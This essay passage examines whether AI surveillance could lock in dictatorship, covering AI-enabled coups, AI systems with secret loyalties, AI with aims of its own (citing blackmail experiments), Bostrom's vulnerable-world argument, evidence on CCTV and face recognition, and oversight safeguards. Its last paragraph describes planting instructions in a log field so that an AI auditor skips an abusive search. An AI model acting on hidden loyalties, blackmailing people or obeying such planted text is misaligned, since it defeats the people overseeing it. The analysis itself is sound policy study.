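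Caplan's judgment is about devices that watch what people do, like Orwell's telescreen. He is much more worried about brain scans that could reveal doubts, genetic tests that could exclude independent-minded people from the party, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. In a summary on Econlib (2005), he wrote that, technologically, "the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

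The disagreement between Caplan and Amodei therefore depends on whether AI could infer a doubt that an official has never expressed. Officials who know that a model is reading their messages will choose their words carefully. The problem of training AI on what frightened people say is probably worst among those whose careers depend on appearing loyal. Some future reformers may not yet have any doubts to detect. It is still unclear how much Gorbachev intended to reform when he took office.

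### AI-enabled coups

A small group might also use AI to seize power in the first place. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this danger in 2025 in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and identify three risk factors:

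- Leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal to them alone. A president who needs officers to arrest the opposition today might then need only systems that follow his instructions.
- Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. An army might buy a system that appears to obey its commanders but takes orders from someone at the company that trained it.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most useful capabilities, so that nobody else could match their planning or defend against their attacks.

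They think the people most likely to stage such a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or projects that build the most advanced AI. They also think it could happen in an established democracy.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin 2025) describes three routes to a coup. Plotters could turn an existing military's AI systems against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. An elected leader may find it easiest to start, because he already controls the police and can present each step as lawful.

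The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Will tech help totalitarians?* (Hanson 2021) that governments fall when a large enough share of local military power coordinates to rebel. Suppose rebels need 30% of a country's military power to win. If human soldiers control all of it, about 30% of them have to join. If AI controls 80%, a rebellion fails even if every human soldier joins, because they control only the remaining 20%. Surveillance makes rebellion harder by preventing people from coordinating, and AI forces reduce what they could achieve if they did.

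No country is close to running its army this way. Most weapons still need people to operate, supply and repair them, and each of those people could refuse. The argument about coups therefore applies only if AI becomes much more capable than it is now, whereas a ruler could use existing AI to look for disloyal officers.

### Rivals for control of the system

The people who run a surveillance system can threaten the ruler it is supposed to protect. In 1979 the director of South Korea's intelligence agency, Kim Jae-gyu, shot dead the country's dictator, Park Chung-hee. Chun Doo-hwan, the head of military intelligence, led the investigation and took control of the army within two months. Stalin protected himself by having two of his secret police chiefs, Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov, shot. After Stalin died, his colleagues feared a third chief, Lavrentiy Beria, and had him shot too.

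This history counts against the claim that surveillance can expose every plotter, because the people who run the system can hide their own plots. Hanson argues that a totalitarian government has to watch its own officials more closely than everyone else. But the people who run that surveillance could hide their plots too, and so could any further layer of watchers.

AI could reduce the number of people a ruler has to trust from thousands of officers to a few dozen engineers. Each engineer would have far more power than an ordinary Stasi officer had. An engineer who secretly designed the system to serve himself or someone else could make it ignore certain messages or fabricate evidence against a rival. Like his subjects, the ruler wouldn't know what information the system had collected about him or whose interests it served.

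A ruler could divide surveillance between rival agencies, as many dictators have done with their armies and police. Separate databases would make it harder for one security chief to take over, but much of AI's advantage comes from linking records held in different places. Without those links, it would be harder to notice, for example, that a general's unexplained trips coincide with a minister's. The ruler could use AI to check for tampering if he had a reliable way to check that AI. Rivalry over control of the surveillance system therefore seems the most serious internal obstacle to a permanent regime, at least until rulers can verify what their AI will do.

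### What happens when the ruler dies

Succession is another objection to the claim that surveillance can block every way a regime could end from within. Caplan considers it the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to relatively normal lives after Mao. Neither reform began because the system had become unaffordable, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms started.

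These successions changed how the parties ruled but didn't remove them from power. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases where a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice. A leader's death is therefore more likely to soften a regime than to end it, though softening would still be a great relief to the people it imprisons.

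A ruler could try to bind his successors by having AI preserve his goals, as Finnveden and colleagues describe. But if the AI obeys whoever holds office, the next ruler can give it new instructions. To prevent this, the first ruler would have to build AI that disobeys his successors. He would have to get its goals right the first time, because nobody could correct them after his death.

### Economic decline and foreign rivals

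If a regime punishes honest reports and unconventional ideas, its economy may grow slowly. Caplan's history suggests that poverty alone doesn't bring down a totalitarian government, so slow growth mainly threatens the premise that no outside rival remains able to intervene. If two economies start at the same size and grow by 1% and 3% a year, the faster one will be 2.7 times as large after 50 years and about seven times as large after a century. The richer country could then afford much better weapons, and its example could appeal to the poorer country's officials.

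But a rival may be able to intervene and still choose not to. South Korea's economy is roughly 60 times the size of North Korea's, yet no one has invaded the North, partly because it has nuclear weapons and China's support. AI might also let a repressive regime do research and run factories without relying on free citizens, which could shrink the gap in growth.

Caplan argues that the danger depends greatly on how many independent countries there are. Suppose each country had a 90% chance of becoming totalitarian within a century, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would do so is 73% with three countries, but about one in 500 million with 190. Countries influence each other, so the real difference would be smaller. Still, even one free country could provide a refuge and a point of comparison.

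Amodei doubts that competition between countries would protect the people living in them. Several autocracies might each have AI powerful enough to prevent conquest by the others, while their citizens had no comparable AI to resist with. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes a similar world, divided into three hostile states. Caplan adds that these states would no longer embarrass each other with better living standards, and that having permanent enemies would help each of them keep its supporters loyal.

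The balance of power between countries could also disappear. Amodei thinks AI may help design its own successors, so that a small lead keeps growing until nobody can catch up. That would make it easier for one regime to eliminate every outside threat, but the lead would last only if other countries couldn't copy, steal or independently develop the same technology.

### AI that fails or has aims of its own

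A regime that replaces its soldiers and officials with AI comes to depend on the AI. This is an objection to the idea that AI labour would be more loyal than human labour. Human soldiers usually defect a few at a time, whereas thousands of copies of one model could all fail on the same day because of a shared flaw or a successful cyberattack. Using several different models would reduce this risk but make each harder to inspect.

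An AI might also pursue aims the ruler never intended. If a dictator gave his police files and drones to a model like those in Anthropic's blackmail experiments, it would have far more opportunity to act on such aims than those models had with an executive's email. He would also have just dismissed the people who might have stopped it.

This is a good objection to the idea that a human dictator could rule permanently, but it offers his subjects little comfort. If AI took power from him and continued the surveillance for its own purposes, they would still be unable to change how they were governed. A breakdown of the surveillance system would be better for them, as long as they could organise before the regime repaired it.

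### When harms accumulate without a coup

Lock-in could also develop without anyone planning it, a route the philosopher Adam Bales describes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales 2025). In his model, AI causes several harms that make each other worse and together add up to a catastrophe. Unlike the sudden coup scenario, the model starts from a world where many governments and companies hold power and change is slow enough for people to follow.

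Bales suggests four ways the harms could weaken a society's ability to respond. Inequality could breed conflict that weakens the state. Repeated cyberattacks and other emergencies could exhaust institutions. Wealthy people could protect themselves and lose interest in solving the problem, and disinformation could make it hard for everyone else to agree on what was happening. Meanwhile, surveillance could give officials material for blackmail and help them identify protesters, which would make it easier for those who already had the most power to get more.

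Weaker institutions can do harm even if officials behave no worse than before. Suppose officials start five abusive surveillance programmes a year, and courts, journalists and legislators end a quarter of the existing ones each year. The number settles at 20, because five new programmes then replace the five that end. If the institutions can end only 5% a year, the number rises towards 100. If they can't end any, it grows for as long as officials keep starting new ones.

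The slower route leaves more time to notice and correct mistakes. Although American oversight has many faults, reforms sharply reduced the FBI's searches for information about Americans in Section 702 data. But the slower route also gives people no definite event to resist, such as a coup, and they rarely protest another database or another unfilled seat on an oversight board.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that people who hand over important decisions to AI and gradually lose influence are not permanently disempowered while they still have a realistic way to regain control. Each step from delegation to dependence to irreversibility needs its own evidence. For example, evidence that a country's surveillance has grown for ten years doesn't show that its voters could never reverse it.

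Bales argues only that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and he gives no probability. He deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong and leaves aside ways AI might help institutions cope. His mechanisms seem more convincing as explanations of how a democracy could become easier to take over than of how a regime could become permanent, because a society too disorganised to prevent abuses might also produce rulers too disorganised to keep power.

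### Published probabilities

Hardly anyone has published a probability for this outcome. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand (reproduced in Econlib, 2008). If such a government were equally likely to emerge in any century, this would be about 0.5% per century. His estimate covers every cause, not just surveillance, and he made it long before today's AI.

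Caplan's probability fell to 0.1% assuming the number of independent countries didn't decrease over the next thousand years, and rose to 25% assuming it fell to one. These are one economist's guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he thinks the risk depends on outside rivals.

Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, but that figure includes extinction and does not separate out permanent dictatorship. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on major global problems, offers no number but considers such a dictatorship not particularly likely. It notes that a regime would have to overcome serious technical obstacles as well as resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world.

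An estimate can be very sensitive to small changes in how likely each premise seems. If a reader gives each of the four premises a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four hold is about 6%. At 80% each it would be 41%, and at 30% each it would be less than 1%. The premises are about AI that nobody has built, so it is hard to rule out any of these figures.

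## Surveillance as protection, and how it could be made accountable

A government that watches everyone might become impossible to remove, but governments need some surveillance to stop people who are preparing a massacre. The case for surveillance gets stronger if new technology lets small groups do more damage.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed, or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they can't un-invent a technology.

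Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments in that world couldn't get rid of all the glass, metal and batteries, and among billions of people somebody would want to destroy a city.

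His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't monitor and intercept people reliably enough to prevent nearly all seriously illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
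- People and states have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

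Surveillance helps mainly when individuals or small groups could cause the destruction, and much less when two states each have a strong reason to strike first. Bostrom notes that tighter control at home may have made wars between states worse by helping governments tax, conscript and persuade their people.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. He imagines a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI interprets the video and sound in real time. If it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the feed and can question the wearer or send police or a drone.

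Bostrom calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, covering everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world output. He doesn't claim that it would cost so little now. At the prices in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, $140 would pay for a model to examine one frame from one camera about every 22 seconds for a year, leaving nothing for tags or officers. Falling prices could make $140 enough.

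Reliability is a harder problem. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an act whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them tried once and a single success were enough to devastate civilisation, the chance of missing any one attacker would have to be no more than about 1 in 12,000 for the system to have an even chance of stopping them all. In 2024, leading software missed about one face in 700 when matching good photographs, and judging a stranger's intentions from video is much harder. A less reliable system could still save many lives if each attacker could destroy only one city.

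### The risk of tyranny

Bostrom warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He also considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because a dangerous discovery might spread within days while the system would take years to build. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because somebody could later put the system into full use, but he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one started in a panic.

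Bostrom offers only one reason in favour of global monitoring, to be weighed against other considerations, and gives no overall verdict. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticised his plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote, but its author later conceded to a commenter that this was sloppy.

Suppose that monitoring would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2%, but would add four percentage points to the chance of a permanent world tyranny. Monitoring would then be worthwhile only if the tyranny were less than twice as bad as the devastation. Survivors of a disaster that killed 15% of humanity could rebuild, whereas nobody could undo a locked-in tyranny. But a black ball might kill everyone. These numbers are invented, and no one has good estimates of the real ones.

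Narrower monitoring is easier to defend. Bostrom suggests starting with the fields that seem most likely to produce a technology that could devastate civilization, for example by tracking key laboratory materials, checking the backgrounds of some laboratory staff, and making suppliers of biological materials verify their customers. These measures would miss a danger from an unexpected field. But they would affect thousands of specialists instead of eight billion people, and records such as DNA orders would be of little use to a future dictator.

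### Cameras and crime

The evidence for the benefits of surveillance is much better for ordinary crime than for imagined catastrophes. A review led by the criminologist Eric Piza pooled 76 evaluations of security cameras, most of them British or American. Crime fell by 13% on average, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018). *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) converts the same result to a 10.1% fall.

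The underlying measure is a relative effect size. It equals 1 if crime changed equally in places with and without cameras, and exceeds 1 if crime fell more or rose less in the places with cameras.

| Type of crime or scheme | Relative effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.22 |
| Violent crime | 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.16 |
| Car parks | 1.59 | 1.05 to 2.39 |
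| Staff watched the cameras live | 1.17 | 1.08 to 1.27 |
| Cameras only recorded | 1.02 | 0.95 to 1.08 |
| Cameras without other measures | 1.08 | 0.99 to 1.18 |
| Cameras with several other measures | 1.51 | 1.22 to 1.88 |

Crime fell by 39% in car parks, but violent crime fell by only about 4%, which may have been due to chance. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, reports a 12% fall in residential areas but no significant overall effect in town and city centres. Gaffney and colleagues add that the average financial return is low, partly because cameras work best against car crime, which costs society relatively little.

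The difference between live and recorded footage matters most for AI, which could watch every camera all the time. But schemes where staff watched live footage may also have had better equipment or closer links with the police. Software that detects crimes won't help much if nobody responds. In an older study of 13 English schemes, many control rooms had no direct line to the police. Operators who saw a crime had to ring the emergency number, and their calls got no priority.

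Gaffney and colleagues rate confidence in the review as low, partly because it didn't assess the risk of bias in each evaluation. The results also varied greatly from place to place, so a city that installs cameras can't count on getting the average effect.

### Police face recognition

*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020, comparing those that had adopted facial recognition with those that hadn't yet. Homicide and other serious violence fell after adoption, and racial disparities in arrests for violent offences didn't grow. By contrast, *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, by Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that facial recognition increased arrests of Black people and reduced arrests of white people.

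The study of 268 cities has the stronger design because it tracks changes within each city. However, it found larger reductions in cities that adopted face recognition earlier, when the software was much worse. This may be because those cities had longer to learn how to use it, or because their police were improving in other ways. A student thesis by Gao, which used Milwaukee as a comparison, found no link between police face recognition and homicide, robbery or assault.

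London's police use live cameras to compare passers-by with a watch list. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in a year, over a quarter of them for offences involving violence against women and girls. The force scanned more than three million faces and had a false alert rate of 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. That is about one false alert per 300,000 people, so even when few passers-by are on the watch list, false alerts needn't overwhelm the police if the software is accurate and the threshold for a match is strict.

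Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. The force says this imbalance isn't statistically significant, but that depends on what share of passers-by were Black. If half were, at least eight of the ten alerts would concern Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If 13.5% were, as in London's population, that would happen less than once in 100,000 times.

The arrests are a real benefit, but they don't measure how much crime the cameras prevented. Police might have found some of these people anyway, and officers posted beside a camera van can't work elsewhere. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 1,010 arrests from 3.5 million scans in 2025, or about three per 10,000. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) considers any expansion disproportionate because the cameras scan so many people who aren't suspected of anything.

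### The NSA's telephone records

Two official reviews examined whether the NSA's collection of nearly all Americans' phone records had helped stop terrorism. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama concluded that the programme had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could readily have obtained the useful records with ordinary orders.

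A month later, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported finding no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, the man who sent money to al-Shabab. Two of the board's five members opposed ending the programme, partly because it might still help against a future plot.

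In 2015, Congress replaced the NSA's bulk collection of phone records with a system in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to a suspect. The new system cost about $100 million over four years. A later report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the system had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have. The NSA shut the system down in 2019.

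These reviews are credible because the reviewers could read classified files. They examined older methods, and AI might find patterns that analysts missed. But better analysis wouldn't answer the main criticism, which was that investigators already had the useful information or could have got it by asking about particular suspects. Targeted collection has a better record. *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that the board's 2023 report valued the Section 702 programme as a whole much more highly than its warrantless searches for information about Americans.

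### Conditions for accountable surveillance

Surveillance is accountable if oversight of it works in practice. An agency's promise to respect privacy is hard to test, so the table lists six conditions for accountability that outsiders can check.

| Condition | What outsiders should be able to check | How an agency could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited purpose | Whether each search serves a purpose on a published list | List "public safety" as a purpose |
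| Independent authorisation | Who approved it, how long they had, and whether the agency could remove them | Send one official more requests than she can read |
| Complete logs | Whether every way of reaching the data leaves a record | Build a tool that doesn't count as a search |
| Outside audit | Whether auditors choose their own samples and see the data | Choose the cases for them |
| Notice to those affected | How many people later learned that they were targets, and how soon | Postpone every notice indefinitely |
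| Deletion | Whether any copies remain after the deadline | Delete the video but keep the AI's description of it |

Governments can tell people they were under surveillance without alerting suspects during an investigation, because the notice can come later. American law generally requires notifying the targets of a police wiretap within 90 days after the order ends, unless a judge agrees to a delay. Notice is harder to give in espionage cases, where it could reveal how an agency found a spy. In those cases, an independent inspector could receive the notice on the target's behalf.

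London's cameras meet some of these conditions. Signs announce them, the force publishes its results, and a court has reviewed the policy and found it lawful, as the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports. But a police officer, rather than a judge, approves each deployment. A system could also meet all six conditions and still discourage people from attending a lawful protest, so meeting them doesn't settle whether a city should have the cameras.

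Detroit shows that a specific rule can change how police behave. After a wrongful arrest, the city agreed in a 2024 settlement not to arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result. Police also need independent evidence before they can put someone identified this way in a line-up, according to BridgeDetroit. They used the technology nine times in 2025, 91% less than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. A defence lawyer can check whether independent evidence existed, which makes this rule much easier to enforce than a general duty to use the software responsibly. The figures don't show how many of the abandoned searches would have solved a crime.

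### Warrants for stored and purchased data

A warrant requirement would make an agency persuade a judge before it searched data it already held for information about an American. The district court in *Hasbajrami* relied on *Riley v. California* when it ruled for such a requirement. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court held that police who lawfully seize a phone still need a warrant to look through it. The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026, a bipartisan bill, would write the requirement into law, with exceptions for emergencies.

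Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that agents with good reason to think an American is involved in a threat could usually meet the standard for a warrant. The argument is least convincing at the start of an investigation, when an agent may have only a phone number from a suspect's contacts. The workload for judges seems manageable, though. At two hours per search, reviewing the FBI's 7,413 searches in 2025 would have taken about nine judges working full time.

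The requirement could fail if agencies declared too many emergencies, or if an AI summary let them read about Americans without running what legally counts as a search. To prevent this, a law could require judges to review every emergency search afterwards, and could define a search by whose information an official sees rather than by what the official types.

Purchased data needs a separate rule. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. A law like this would have to cover inferences as well as records, because otherwise a broker could analyze the records with AI and sell only the conclusions, such as a list of people who probably attend a certain mosque.

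### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans using AI to build face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or camera footage. It also bans using AI to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, or to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality or traits.

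The article generally bans police from using live face recognition in public places too, but it allows a country to permit this by law for three purposes:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

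A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

This gives police a much narrower purpose than "public safety", but the ban has large gaps. It covers live recognition, but the Act lets police search recorded footage under looser rules, so a force could record a protest today and identify the marchers next week. The word "solely" lets police use a prediction if they combine it with other facts about the person. The rule on inferring politics covers faces and other biometric data, so it wouldn't stop a language model from inferring someone's politics from their posts, although data protection law might.

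The Act also exempts systems that states use only for national security. Barez and colleagues say this leaves the area open to challenge and interpretation. The exemption matters because intelligence agencies may hold the most data and operate with the most secrecy.

### Logs, locks and limited answers

Engineers can make some of these rules harder to break. In a tamper-evident log, a computer gives each entry a short code that depends on its text and on the code before it:

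*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*).

Here *H* is a function that gives a completely different code if anyone changes even one letter in its input. Altering an old entry therefore changes every later code. If an outside body receives the latest code each day, it can detect the change. The method can't reveal a search that nobody logged.

One remedy is to encrypt the data and release the key only after the log has recorded a request. Several institutions could also hold parts of the key. Suppose five hold one part each, any three parts unlock the data, and each institution has a 10% chance of agreeing to an improper request. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three agree is about 0.9%. Splitting the key would offer little protection if one president appointed the heads of all five. Bostrom proposes a similar arrangement under the name "structured transparency".

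Encryption can also keep an agency from getting the data at all. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so someone who taps the network learns who wrote to whom but not what they said. After Salt Typhoon broke into American phone companies, the US government's cybersecurity agency advised senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted services. Police object that criminals use them too. According to Barez and colleagues, an EU working group that included senior officials recommended ways for police to get around encryption. But thieves could exploit any access built for the police. Encryption also doesn't protect messages from a device that can see the screen, as Bostrom's freedom tags could.

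Other methods answer one question without revealing the rest of the records. In 2010 the FBI obtained the numbers of more than 150,000 phones while looking for two bank robbers, because it wanted to know which phone had been near several of the robberies. Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum showed in 2014 how investigators could find such a phone without seeing all the others. A simplified version works like this:

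1. Each phone company encrypts its list of numbers with its own secret key.
2. It passes the list to the other companies, which each add a layer of encryption.
3. The order of the layers makes no difference, so a number ends up as the same code on every list.
4. The companies decrypt only the codes that appear on all the lists.

This procedure would have protected nearly all of the 150,000 phone owners. But it could also be used to find everyone who had attended three protests, so a judge still has to approve the query.

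Differential privacy protects people in published statistics by adding random noise, so that including or leaving out one person hardly changes the result. An agency that counted phones in a square could add an average error of ten people. Nobody could then tell from the published count whether a particular person was there, but a crowd of 10,000 would still be obvious. Barez and colleagues write that stronger privacy makes the results less accurate, which may discourage agencies from using differential privacy.

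### AI for the people who watch the state

Palantir's Alex Karp says that the access limits and search logs in its software make oversight possible. Paper files and shared spreadsheets rarely have either. But the agency that buys the software sets the access limits and decides who reads the logs. Barez and colleagues point out that suppliers can also use trade secrecy to withhold technical details, even from well-resourced oversight committees. Karp is right that the software makes oversight possible, but only a law can make an agency open its logs to an independent inspector.

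In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel doubts that citizens can use AI to check the government as effectively as the government can use AI to monitor them. He thinks AI gives everyone more leverage over the assets and authority they already have, and the government starts with a monopoly on violence. The government could also gain a workforce that never questions orders.

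His doubt is well founded, but the balance depends heavily on who has unread records. AI makes reading cheap, which most helps whoever has far more material than they can read. That is usually true of agencies, while citizens and legislators usually can't get the records. When they can, AI helps them too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation examined 12 million Flock searches. If each took up 100 tokens, a model could read them all for about $120 at the price Patel assumes for camera frames.

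Courts and legislators have the most to gain from using AI to examine records, because they can demand records that citizens can't. A committee with five staff members could have AI compare an agency's testimony with thousands of pages of its internal reports. A defence lawyer could search years of police records for cases in which the same software picked the wrong person. Neither could do much with a summary written by the agency. In the Netherlands, according to Barez and colleagues, members of parliament found out only through leaks that a secret system was scoring people for welfare fraud.

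Citizens can also use AI to hide from surveillance, for instance by scrambling their faces in photographs. Barez and colleagues support research on such tools but expect an arms race, because the people doing the surveillance can update their software too. Hiding protects only the person who does it, while access to an agency's logs could protect everyone the agency watches.

Patel fears that governments could misuse laws meant to make AI safe. A government with the power to ban models for an "autonomy risk" might use it to ban a model that refuses to help with mass surveillance. A warrant requirement or a right to inspect logs avoids this danger because it restricts the agency doing the surveillance without giving it power over what AI companies build.

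Overseers who use AI to check an agency's search logs need control of their own model. If the agency supplied the model, the agency could train it to overlook certain searches. Even with an independent model, an official could use the field for explaining a search to enter instructions that the model should ignore it. Inspectors could test for such failures by secretly adding improper searches to the log. If the model found 180 out of 200, it would probably catch between 86% and 94% of similar abuses, but it would miss any that were never logged.
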